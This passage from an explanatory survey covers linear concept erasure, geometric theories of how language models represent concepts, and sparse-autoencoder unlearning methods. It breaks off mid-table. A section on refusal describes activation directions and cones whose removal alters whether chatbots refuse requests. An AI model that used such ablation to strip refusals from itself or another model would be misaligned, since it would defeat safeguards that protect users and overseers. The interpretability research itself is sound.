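Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, introduced a method called SPLINCE to protect a second label. If g is the covariance of the activations with the unwanted label and t is their covariance with the label to keep, SPLINCE requires:

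- Pg = 0, so that no linear predictor can read the unwanted label
- Pt = t, so that the covariance with the useful label stays exactly the same

It uses the matrix that changes the activations least while meeting both conditions. The conditions conflict if g and t point along the same line, because P cannot both erase and preserve the same direction.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the useful label has covariance (1, 1) with the activations, as Ben's labels do. SPLINCE must send (1, 0) to (0, 0) and (1, 1) to itself. Only one matrix does both, and it sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂). The average squared change is 2 instead of LEACE's 1.5 because SPLINCE also has to keep the useful covariance.

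Both edits, however, keep only x₂. A new linear classifier trained on either version can adjust its weights to compensate for the different scaling. Holstege and colleagues proved that such classifiers make identical predictions when trained to the optimum with no penalty on large weights. SPLINCE therefore cannot give a new linear classifier information that LEACE removes, but it can help when the later layers stay unchanged, for instance inside a language model, because those layers were trained on activations with the original covariance.

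### Leakage among patients with the same diagnosis

In a study published in November 2026, He and colleagues found a conflict that no choice of projection can remove. They consider a hospital that shares activations from chest X-rays instead of the X-rays. Recipients may use the activations to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, but they should not learn whether a patient has a chest tube, because that reveals past treatment.

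The two labels are strongly related because doctors use chest tubes to treat pneumothorax. The researchers used 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand, in which experts had marked the tubes. About 88 percent of the images with a tube showed pneumothorax, compared with 11 percent of those without.

Suppose a linear score averages 1 for images with pneumothorax and 0 for the others, whether or not a tube is present. Its average is then 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for images without one, matching the share of each group that has pneumothorax. Linear guardedness requires these two averages to be equal, so the score has to change. If the average scores for the two diagnoses still differ by 1 within each group, the score must average 0.77 lower for images with a tube than for images without one that have the same diagnosis, and anyone who knows the diagnosis can then infer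 something about the tube from the score.

He and colleagues proved in general that when the two labels are correlated, activations that keep a linear signal of the diagnosis cannot be linearly guarded both overall and within each diagnosis. This also applies to SPLINCE, because it deliberately keeps that signal.

The researchers tested three versions of the activations from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays. The third used their own method, TC-LEACE, which removes the covariance with tubes separately among images with and without pneumothorax but leaves the overall correlation between tubes and diagnosis in place.

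| AUROC | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker detects tubes without being told the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Attacker told the diagnosis separates tubes within it | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Linear classifier detects pneumothorax | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Small neural network detects pneumothorax | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The diagnosis alone is enough to detect tubes with an AUROC of 0.886. The second row shows that LEACE did not hide everything beyond the diagnosis, but an auditor who only compared the 0.886 with the 0.804 in the first row might conclude that it did.

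LEACE also harmed the permitted task. After the edit, the linear classifier separated untreated pneumothorax from images with neither pneumothorax nor a chest tube with an AUROC of about 0.81. For pneumothorax with a chest tube, the AUROC was only about 0.61, although these cases had been easier to classify before the edit. TC-LEACE avoided most of this damage, and the attacker who knew the diagnosis did about equally well against both methods.

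Some of the remaining leakage could have come from fitting the edit on one set of patients and testing it on another. To check, the researchers also fitted each method on the activations to be released. A linear attacker who knew the diagnosis still scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, but 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. The linear leakage therefore came from the target LEACE was given, as the proof predicts, though neither method stopped neural-network attackers.

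The hospital results come from one pair of labels, and only about 170 images showed a tube without pneumothorax. The CelebA results cover 85 pairs of attributes, most of them weakly correlated. TC-LEACE clearly reduced the damage only for the strongly correlated pairs, and its advantage across all 85 was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

An earlier result fits the same explanation. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's activations for biographies, then compared how often a classifier correctly identified the profession of men and women who had the same one. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 with the original classifier, but rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the edited activations. LEACE had made the average activations for men and women equal overall, but not within each profession.

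The hospital's request to "remove chest tubes" was therefore ambiguous, even though experts had labelled every tube. It could mean removing everything that helps to predict a tube, including much of the diagnosis, or removing only the information about tubes in the activations that the diagnosis doesn't already give. LEACE is designed for the first and TC-LEACE for the second.

### Separating two concepts before erasing one

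If a useful concept and an unwanted one overlap, another option is to change the activations to reduce the overlap before erasing the unwanted concept. In October 2026, Pont and Garth tested this in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*.

One approach scores each concept by how much better a predictor does with the activations than without them. It measures the interaction between two concepts by erasing one with LEACE and recording how much the other's score falls. A method from topology then summarises these numbers by treating concepts as peaks, joined by passes whose height reflects the interaction. To separate two concepts, the approach trains a transformation of the activations to lower the pass between them while preserving the useful peak.

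Erasing Ann's version of "horse" reduces the share of variance explained in Ben's labels from two thirds to one half, so by the same measure the interaction is one quarter. So two raters can agree on 83 percent of pictures even though their concepts interact rather weakly in the model.

Pont and Garth used one image dataset and three text datasets, each with a useful label to predict and an unwanted one to erase. The image dataset was Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds and the background can be misleading. The table gives the percent accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy, such as waterbirds shown on land. After erasure, a linear predictor could recover little of the unwanted label on any of the datasets.

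| Data | No erasure | LEACE | SPLINCE | Separation, then LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56.5 | 13.7 | 13.7 | 74.5 |
| Biographies | 78.8 | 59.5 | 59.0 | 81.6 |
| Tweets | 39.2 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 58.0 |
| Online comments | 53.3 | 52.6 | 52.6 | 60.6 |

LEACE and SPLINCE have nearly identical results, as expected from Holstege and colleagues' proof for retrained linear classifiers. On Waterbirds, erasing the background with either method does far worse than leaving it in. Separating the concepts before erasure raised worst-group accuracy for all seven erasure methods tested, by 21.9 percentage points on average. Most of that average comes from Waterbirds, where the gain was about 54 points.

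The topology itself probably contributed little to these gains, because each test involved only two concepts and so had only one interaction to reduce. The separation step also relies on labels for both the useful concept and the unwanted one. This is reasonable when a model has one task, such as identifying birds, but someone who asks a general-purpose model to forget horses would have to supply labels for every nearby concept it should remember.

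## Concepts as directions and cones in activation space

A developer could avoid collecting labels if training had already given the model a separate internal structure for "horse". Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny expects that knowing how language models organize general concepts would make it easier to change the information they store about each one. The simplest proposal is that each concept has its own direction in activation space.

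### One direction per concept

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model encodes high-level concepts as directions in activation space. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that researchers have meant three different things by this:

- Subspace: the differences between "woman" and "man", "queen" and "king", and similar pairs all lie along one line.
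- Measurement: a linear predictor can read the concept from an activation.
- Intervention: adding a vector to the activation changes this concept and no other.

They showed how the three are connected. A language model turns the text so far into an activation λ, and it has an output vector γ(y) for every token y. The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). A two-valued concept such as male/female has a linear representation if a single vector v satisfies the following for every pair of words that differ only in that concept:

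γ("queen") − γ("king") = (a positive number) × v

Every pair shares the same v, though the number multiplying it can vary. We can therefore use λ·v to measure the concept, because the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are λ·(γ("queen") − γ("king")), which is a positive multiple of λ·v. Under further assumptions, adding a matching vector to λ raises those log-odds without changing any concept that can vary freely alongside this one. Language is one such concept, since French has "roi" and "reine".

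Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts, including verb tenses, country/capital and English/French, in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words lined up with the concept's direction much better than differences between random words. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. When they added the male/female vector after the words "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

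If the hypothesis held exactly, removing a concept would require deleting only one direction. Projecting v out of λ would make λ·v zero, so the model would assign equal probability to "king" and "queen" in every context.

The projection also removes other information, and which information depends on which directions count as perpendicular to v. Training doesn't determine this. If we multiply all the output vectors by an invertible matrix and compensate in the activations, every probability stays the same but the angles can change. Park and colleagues choose coordinates in which concepts that can vary independently of each other are perpendicular. They estimate these coordinates by whitening the output vectors, while LEACE whitens the activations.

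A second difficulty is that male/female is a contrast. Deleting it would leave the model able to talk about people but unable to distinguish the sexes. "Horse" has no natural opposite, so there are no word pairs from which to calculate its direction.

### Categories and their subtypes

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended the definition to features such as "is an animal". Adding the animal vector must make animal words more likely without changing their relative odds. The vector must therefore have the same dot product with every animal word. If the dot product were larger for "dog" than for "cat", adding the vector would favour "dog" over "cat". With a suitable choice of origin, the vector's dot product with every other word is zero.

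An exact representation of this kind would leave no borderline cases, because "mule" would get either the full score for "horse" or none. The researchers expect training to produce only approximate representations, with scores that cluster around those two values, so "mule" could score somewhere in between.

They tested this on WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. For each of 957 noun and verb categories, they estimated a vector from 70 percent of the words and scored the rest, with 1 meaning full membership. In the small language model Gemma-2B, the held-out nouns scored close to 1 on average and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0.

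So the model's geometry extends a partial word list in roughly the way WordNet does. However, lexicographers supplied the lists, and each category needed at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary, which excludes concepts as narrow as "mare".

A set of alternatives such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish becomes a polytope, a flat-sided shape with the members' vectors at its corners. Three members form a triangle, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane.

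The hierarchy appears as right angles. Park and colleagues proved that, where exact vectors exist, the vector for a parent concept is perpendicular to the difference between a subtype's vector and its own:

animal ⊥ (mammal − animal)

The mammal vector is therefore the animal vector plus a perpendicular part specific to mammals. Deleting the animal direction removes the shared part from every subtype's vector and leaves their perpendicular parts unchanged.

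A two-dimensional example shows how this would affect the concept of a horse. The output vectors are (1, 1) for "mare", (1, −1) for "stallion" and (0, 0) for "truck", so the horse vector is (1, 0). The table gives the probability of each word, in percent, if these were the only three words in the vocabulary.

| Activation | "mare" | "stallion" | "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses in general: (1, 0) | 42 | 42 | 16 |
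| The same after deleting "horse": (0, 0) | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| A mare: (1, 1) | 79 | 11 | 11 |
| The same after deleting "horse": (0, 1) | 67 | 9 | 24 |

The model loses its general tendency to produce horse words, but when the text is about a mare, "mare" is still by far the most likely word. Someone who asked the model to forget horses would probably count this as leakage.

Deleting the second coordinate as well would complete the removal, but if mares differ from stallions along the same male/female direction as queens from kings, the model would also lose that distinction for people. Deleting only the second coordinate wouldn't remove mares alone either. "Mare" and "stallion" would then have the same vector, so the model would still treat both as horses but couldn't tell them apart.

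The experiments partly support this picture. Park and colleagues added parent directions but did not delete any. Adding the plant-to-animal direction raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, while the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words changed by only −0.06 on average. The change varied across the reptile and mammal pairs, with a standard deviation of 1.2, enough to multiply or divide the odds by about three.

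*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the LessWrong forum, objects that the same right angles and polytopes appear practically everywhere, including where they shouldn't. An earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language*, reports them for random, meaningless categories. It also finds that the directions for joy and sadness are perpendicular, although opposites might be expected to point in opposite directions.

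This is a strong objection to the polytopes, because almost any four vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions form a tetrahedron. The right angles have better support. They disappeared when Park and colleagues replaced the parent with a random category. They persisted at first with shuffled vectors, because a parent's word list includes all of its subtype's words. When the researchers drew separate samples of words for parent and subtype, the right angles remained only for the real vectors. All of this concerns the model's final layer, and how to define suitable coordinates for earlier layers is an open question.

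### The circle of weekdays

Some concepts may not have a direction of their own. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need two or more dimensions. They needed a test for when a two-dimensional feature is a single unit, because any point in a plane can be described by two separate numbers.

They define a feature as a function that gives each relevant input a point in a space of some number of dimensions. It is reducible if rotating and shifting the axes can split its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

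- The parts are independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of place names might work this way.
- The feature is a mixture of two distributions that never overlap, and in one of them b is always zero. Breeds of dog would qualify if each breed had its own axis and only one was active at a time.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift achieves either. Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so two scores measure how close they come. The first is the least information that a and b share across all rotations. The second is the largest fraction of points that fall in a narrow band around a line.

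Seven points spaced evenly around a circle do badly on both, because knowing one coordinate always narrows down the other and no line passes through more than two of the points. Engels and colleagues found such circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They searched with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into sums of learned vectors, and grouped vectors that pointed in similar directions. The weekday group ranked ninth out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2 on the two scores combined.

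The researchers tested whether models use the circle by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly. The researchers then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer did. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 of the 49 right, so finding a structure in a model doesn't show that the model can use it for a given task.

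Suppose a developer wants to delete Monday. If Monday is at (1, 0) on the circle, the obvious edit is to project out the first coordinate. The second coordinates then place the days along a line:

| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.97 | −0.78 |

Monday is still 0.43 away from its nearest neighbours. Tuesday and Wednesday were 0.87 apart on the circle and are now only 0.19 apart, so the edit has done more to make those two days harder to tell apart than to hide Monday. Deleting the whole plane would remove Monday and the other six days from it.

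The circle can also represent borderline cases. In Mistral 7B, "very late on Monday" is closer to Tuesday than "Monday" is. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) cites a more radical view, based on work with numbers, that concepts consist of stable relations rather than separate objects. On that view, Monday consists of its relations to the other days, so there is nothing specific to Monday to delete.

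It is unclear how many concepts are like weekdays. Engels and colleagues found few other multi-dimensional features they could interpret, and they don't know whether more exist. Their definition is purely statistical, so it doesn't by itself show which features a model uses as units.

### Refusal: from a line to a cone

Refusal, in which a chatbot declines a request, is a useful test case because several groups have measured it in similar models. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues searched for other directions with the same effect and found regions of them.

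They describe such a region as a cone. Take N perpendicular unit vectors b₁ to b_N. The cone contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_Nb_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

except the zero vector. Two such vectors give a quarter of a plane, and three give an eighth of three-dimensional space. Negative coefficients are excluded because they could work against refusal.

A cone in activation space is a concept cone for refusal if every direction in it controls refusal. Moving activations further along each direction must make refusal steadily more likely, and removing that direction must affect refusals without changing how the model responds to harmless requests.

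Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions, perhaps because their activations contain more numbers (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter version and 1,536 in the smallest) and so have room for more perpendicular directions. But the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as dimensions were added, so the number of dimensions depends on how small an effect is counted.

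Perpendicular directions may still share a mechanism. Deleting one leaves the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers are nonlinear and can mix the two. The researchers took a direction of the kind Arditi and colleagues describe and a second one perpendicular to it, and deleted each in turn. Each deletion made the activations in later layers point less strongly along the other direction.

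They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions u and v meet it if, in every layer considered:

- cos(x, u) is the same whether or not v has been deleted
- cos(x, v) is the same whether or not u has been deleted

Here x is the activation at that layer, and the cosine measures how closely x aligns with the direction. Several refusal directions nearly met this condition with one another. Each new direction had a weaker effect than the last, but in Gemma 2 2B their effects added up, which suggests they do not all act through the same mechanism.

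*Minionese*, a study of 18 languages, makes refusal look simpler. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) fitted five-dimensional cones in three models and measured how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie along each direction. The table gives these margins.

| Model | First direction, English | First direction, other languages | Second direction, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.7 | 5.3 | −0.9 |
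| Aya-Expanse-8B | 6.1 | 3.8 | −0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.8 | 0.75 | near zero or negative |

Only the first direction transfers from English to other languages, and its margin is almost zero in the languages with the least training data. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that refusal across languages is effectively one-dimensional.

The two findings are compatible because they come from different measurements. Wollschläger and colleagues changed activations and observed what the model did. Ifebi and colleagues fitted their cones to stored activations, so their margins measure how well a direction separates prompts, not whether it affects refusal. Their method also favours a single strong direction. It starts from the line between the average activations for refused and answered prompts, and penalises later directions for having larger English margins than earlier ones. If a margin is a difference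 between averages, most of it will lie along one direction, however the model uses the others.

### From several directions to several concepts

Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they optimised all their independent directions towards the same target responses, so they may have found several ways of producing one behaviour rather than several concepts. The experiments therefore don't establish their claim that the directions "correspond to distinct underlying concepts".

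Directions from different kinds of refusal are better evidence that refusal is several concepts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) calculated a separate direction for each of eleven kinds, including refusals of hate speech, of questions with missing information, and of requests that treat the model as if it had a body. Cosines between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Safety and policy refusals mostly grouped together, separately from refusals caused by missing information or ability. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) also found internal features that selectively affect refusals in their own category.

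Joad and colleagues nevertheless describe the eleven directions as one shared control. Pushing the model along almost any of them made it refuse both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected how the refusal was worded, for example as a legal warning or a confused reply. The directions also shared many sparse autoencoder features.

This is the best case for a single concept, but the results are less uniform than that description suggests. In Gemma, every direction raised the refusal rate for harmful requests to at least 92 percent, which is so high that differences between directions are hard to see. In Qwen, the rate stayed at 50 percent with the direction for incomplete requests.

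Whether refusal is one concept therefore depends on the presence criterion. All eleven kinds belong together if the criterion is only that the model declined, but they form at least two groups if the criterion also includes the reason. The geometry shows which divisions a model could support, but someone still has to choose between them.

A single direction doesn't necessarily represent a single concept either. A direction learned from labels can also pick up whatever is correlated with them. For example, a direction for "horse" can include outdoor scenery.

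Deleting one independent direction leaves the others in place, so a developer has to find them all, whether they count as one concept or several. Wollschläger and colleagues could not rule out further regions that control refusal, even after searching specifically for them. Likewise, finding and deleting a direction for "horse" would not show that it was the only one.

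## Concepts as features of a sparse autoencoder

Researchers found the cones of refusal directions by searching for one behaviour at a time, so they may have missed some directions. A sparse autoencoder is meant to list all of a model's directions at once, without labels. If the list were right, a developer could look up "horse", delete the entry and know that nothing else in the model encoded horses.

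### Training a dictionary

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation x from the model under study, converts it into a longer list of numbers f that are nearly all zero, and rebuilds the activation from that list:

- f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
- x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b. The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each position in f is a feature. It has a strength, which varies with the input, and a fixed direction, which is one column of W_dec. The rebuilt activation x̂ is therefore a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. The directions make up the dictionary, and the researcher chooses its size before training.

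The loss has two main parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × S(f)

The first part measures the error in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises active features, often by adding up their strengths, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths for each input. Researchers then work out what a feature represents by examining the texts or pictures that activate it most.

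Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would find a canonical set of features, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025). Such a set would be unique, complete and atomic (no feature could be split into smaller ones). It would settle what counts as one concept for a given model. If the set had a single feature for horses, "horse" would be one concept, and a mule would belong to it if the feature were active on mules.

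### Features that smaller dictionaries miss

Leask and colleagues tested completeness by moving features between dictionaries of different sizes, a method they call stitching. They trained eight sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and also used two published autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B.

If adding a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one lowers the reconstruction error, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the reconstruction now counts it twice. In that case, the researchers replaced the feature's counterparts in the smaller dictionary with the new feature instead of adding it alongside them.

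Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers sorted features by direction. In GPT-2, they counted a feature as new if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary were missing from the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". Its cosine similarity to the nearest features in the smallest dictionary was about 0.3. The smallest dictionary's error was 3.29 when this feature was active and 2.70 otherwise.

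Adding all the new features cut the smallest dictionary's error by almost 10 percent. The researchers could move step by step from 768 features to 12,288 by adding new features and swapping the others. On average, both kinds of step reduced the error. The error was still falling at the largest size, from 1.21 with 49,152 features to 1.14 with 98,304.

Training is fairly repeatable for dictionaries of the same size, with 94 percent of features in one having a close counterpart in another. The list of concepts therefore depends mostly on the dictionary size, which the researcher chooses.

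### The parts of Einstein

The sparsity penalty rewards combining concepts that the dictionary already has. A larger dictionary may therefore add combined concepts as well as missing ones, so it isn't necessarily better.

Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. Six features can represent three colours and three shapes, with two active for each picture. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only "blue square". Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length one, each with strength one, and the penalty is the sum of the strengths. The penalty for the pair is then 2. A single feature of length one pointing midway between them gives the same activation with a strength of √2, so its penalty is about 1.41. The combined feature therefore has a lower penalty, even though colour and shape vary independently.

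To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in one of their GPT-2 dictionaries. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features of its own, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for:

- science and scientists
- famous people
- space and astronomy
- German
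- electricity
- words starting with a capital E

Rugby broke down into sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. The Android operating system included a part for Californian cities.

The meta-latents explained 55.47 percent of the variance in the directions, so these descriptions leave out nearly half of it. To test whether the meta-latents made sense, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the explanations of a feature's meta-latents and asked it to pick the feature from five options. It was right for 73 percent of 1,000 features, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. However, the wrong options were random features, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough to choose correctly.

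The smaller dictionaries provide better evidence that the parts are real. The meta-latents pointed in much the same directions as features from an ordinary dictionary of similar size, and replacing them with the nearest such features made the rebuilt directions only slightly worse. This doesn't make the smaller features atomic, because someone also chose the size of the second dictionary.

A developer who wants a model to forget Einstein could delete the Einstein feature from the large dictionary. A dictionary without that feature would have only features for parts of the concept, such as "German", "famous" and "scientist". Deleting those would also affect what the model knows about Max Planck, who was all three.

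### Why the S feature ignored "short"

A broad concept can also be spread over several features, in two ways. In feature splitting, a small dictionary has one feature for the concept, and a larger dictionary has several narrower ones. In feature absorption, the broad feature remains but does not activate on some cases of the concept, because narrower features represent those cases instead.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied both with a concept whose instances nobody disputes, the first letter of a word. It gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and compared the features of published sparse autoencoders with linear predictors trained on the letters.

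One autoencoder had two features for the letter L, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. This kind of splitting is easy to handle, since a developer can find both features and delete them together.

Absorption is harder to notice. Another autoencoder had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81 (a score of 1 means no misses and no false alarms). But the feature was inactive on the word "short", even though the model could spell it, and a feature for "short" was active instead. The "short" feature's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the S predictor's direction as the main S feature's was, but the feature activated about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of "starts with S".

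When the researchers tested this by deleting the "short" feature, the model's preference for the letter S over the other letters fell sharply. When they removed the S component from the feature's direction and deleted only the rest, there was no significant effect.

The sparsity penalty explains absorption the same way it explains blue squares. The word "short" always starts with S, so one feature containing both directions incurs a smaller penalty than two separate features. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial concepts in perpendicular directions. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When the second could occur only with the first, the first feature became "the first concept without the second", and the second feature's direction included both.

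They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it counts only cases in which the main features don't activate at all and one other feature clearly takes over.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, deleting the horse direction, (1, 0), from a mare's activation, (1, 1), lowered the probability of "mare" from 79 to 67 percent. A dictionary with absorption might have one feature along (1, 0) for horses and another along (1, 1) for mares. Only the second is active on a mare, so deleting the horse feature would leave the probability at 79 percent. The developer would also have to delete the mare feature, and perhaps others for stallions, foals and ponies. The number of these features would depend on the size of the dictionary.

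### Dictionaries with parents and children

One response is to build the hierarchy into training. Matryoshka autoencoders, introduced in 2025, are trained to reconstruct the activation several times, first from a small group of features and then from larger groups that include the small one. This keeps some features general.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) goes further by assigning features to parent features. A child feature can be active only when its parent is, so a "mare" feature could not keep its parent "horse" feature from activating. In GPT-2 Small, both designs had much less splitting and absorption than an ordinary top-k autoencoder, and fewer features that combined separate concepts.

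In a tree of this kind, switching off a parent before calculating its children's strengths would also switch off all the children. A developer could then delete "horse" with one operation, if "horse" had the right children in the tree.

Earlier work treated one feature as the child of another if the parent was active whenever the child was. Cao and colleagues show how this test can fail. One feature was active mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but it was also weakly active on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The test therefore counted a feature for those political words as its child. A developer who used the test to decide what to delete along with "time" would have deleted the political feature.

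The researchers therefore also require the parent's direction to help rebuild the child's concept. Their trees satisfied both conditions far more often than other designs, but some pairs still failed. The trees also had many features that were never active, and someone has to choose the number and size of the levels.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, suggest that a tree may be the wrong structure. They treat a concept as the set of inputs it applies to and a feature as the set of inputs that activate it. They returned to the first-letter task with 36 autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and 168,964 tokens. For each letter, they took the least frequently active feature that activated on at least 70 percent of the tokens starting with that letter.

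That feature closely matched the letter in only 5 percent of cases. Most of the features were too broad. Those for B, for instance, were also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and the features tended to be active on tokens with the letter in second place. The model-based concept seems to be roughly "has this letter near the start", and English has no word for it.

About half of what activated the absorbing features did not start with the letter in question, so these features were not simply subtypes either. In one dictionary, the S feature missed 682 tokens that start with S, and 306 of them activated a feature for the fragment "st", which was also active on "estanding". In other cases, the missed tokens were spread across many features, mostly for individual words or stems, with each taking about 1 percent.

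This is consistent with Chanin and colleagues' artificial example, which shows that a strict hierarchy is enough to cause absorption but doesn't rule out other causes. But it makes deletion harder, because a developer who wants to remove everything that starts with S might have to delete dozens of features, many of which are also used for words that should stay.

### SAeUron: one feature for dogs, three for horses

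Developers have built removal methods on these dictionaries despite their faults. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders on a version of Stable Diffusion, one for 50 artistic styles and one for 20 kinds of object. Each dictionary had 20,480 features, with 32 active at each position in the picture.

To find the features for a target, the method gives every feature a score at each denoising step:

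score = (share of total feature strength on target pictures) − (share of total feature strength on other pictures)

Features above a chosen percentile count as the target. Whenever one of them is more active than its average, the method multiplies its strength by a negative number, which pushes the activation away from the concept. The model's parameters stay the same.

Cywiński and Deja found that one feature was enough for every style, while objects needed 1.9 on average. The percentile cutoff determines these numbers. With 20,480 features, a cutoff at the 99.999th percentile selects one feature, the 99.995th selects two and the 99.99th selects three. They tuned the cutoff separately for each object, which gave one feature for dogs and three for horses. In a dictionary twice as large, the same cutoff for horses would select about five. A feature active on only a few horse pictures, as an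 absorbing "mare" feature might be, would probably score too low to be selected.

The method worked very well for styles. Classifiers failed to recognise the erased style in 96.8 percent of pictures, and still recognised other styles in 98.7 percent and objects in 98.1 percent. When the method erased an object, classifiers failed to recognise it in 84.2 percent of pictures, and still recognised other objects in 90.1 percent and styles in 76.8 percent. SalUn, an older method that retrains selected parameters, did better on all three measures for objects, with 86.9, 96.4 and 99.6 percent.

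The method works much less well on concepts missing from the autoencoder's training data. When the researchers trained an autoencoder on only half the styles, erasure succeeded 99.8 percent of the time for those styles and 51.0 percent for the rest. The released features also did not cover "castle", even though the 20 objects include architecture and towers. Wang and colleagues therefore had to leave that target out when they included SAeUron in their comparison of thirteen methods.

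The settings also matter. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), which introduces a rival method, reports that SAeUron erased its targets 100 percent of the time in Stable Diffusion 1.4 but lowered a CLIP-based score for general image generation from 25.75 to 14.07. The paper reports that the rival method erased 96.83 percent and lowered the score only to 24.57.

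Two later methods bring labels back into training. *SAEmnesia* (2025) uses supervised sparse autoencoders, and *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) trains features to separate by concept identity. This could make the right features easier to find, but a clean "horse" feature would no longer be evidence that the model itself represents horses as a separate concept, because the separation would come from the training labels.

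### PISCES: editing what the features point to

In language models, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, use features to change the parameters permanently. Their method, PISCES, edits the parts of each layer known as MLPs, which appear to store much of a model's factual knowledge. An MLP's output is a sum of fixed parameter vectors, each multiplied by a number that depends on the input. The method has four steps:

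1. For every feature, calculate which words in the model's vocabulary its direction makes most and least likely. Select features whose lists contain many words related to the target and few others, then check the selection by hand.
2. Break each parameter vector down into features, and find the vectors in which a selected feature is strong.
3. Replace the strength of the selected features in those vectors with a negative number.
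4. Rebuild the vectors and put them back into the model.

The researchers erased eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, guns, golf and uranium, from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares PISCES with ELM and representation misdirection (RMU). Each figure is a percentage of the original model's performance, averaged over the concepts. For Harry Potter, similar topics included *The Lord of the Rings* and Marvel. The last column shows accuracy on the target after further training on related text with the answers removed.

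| Model and method | Target | Similar topics | General knowledge | Target after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Gemma, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Llama, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |
| Llama, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
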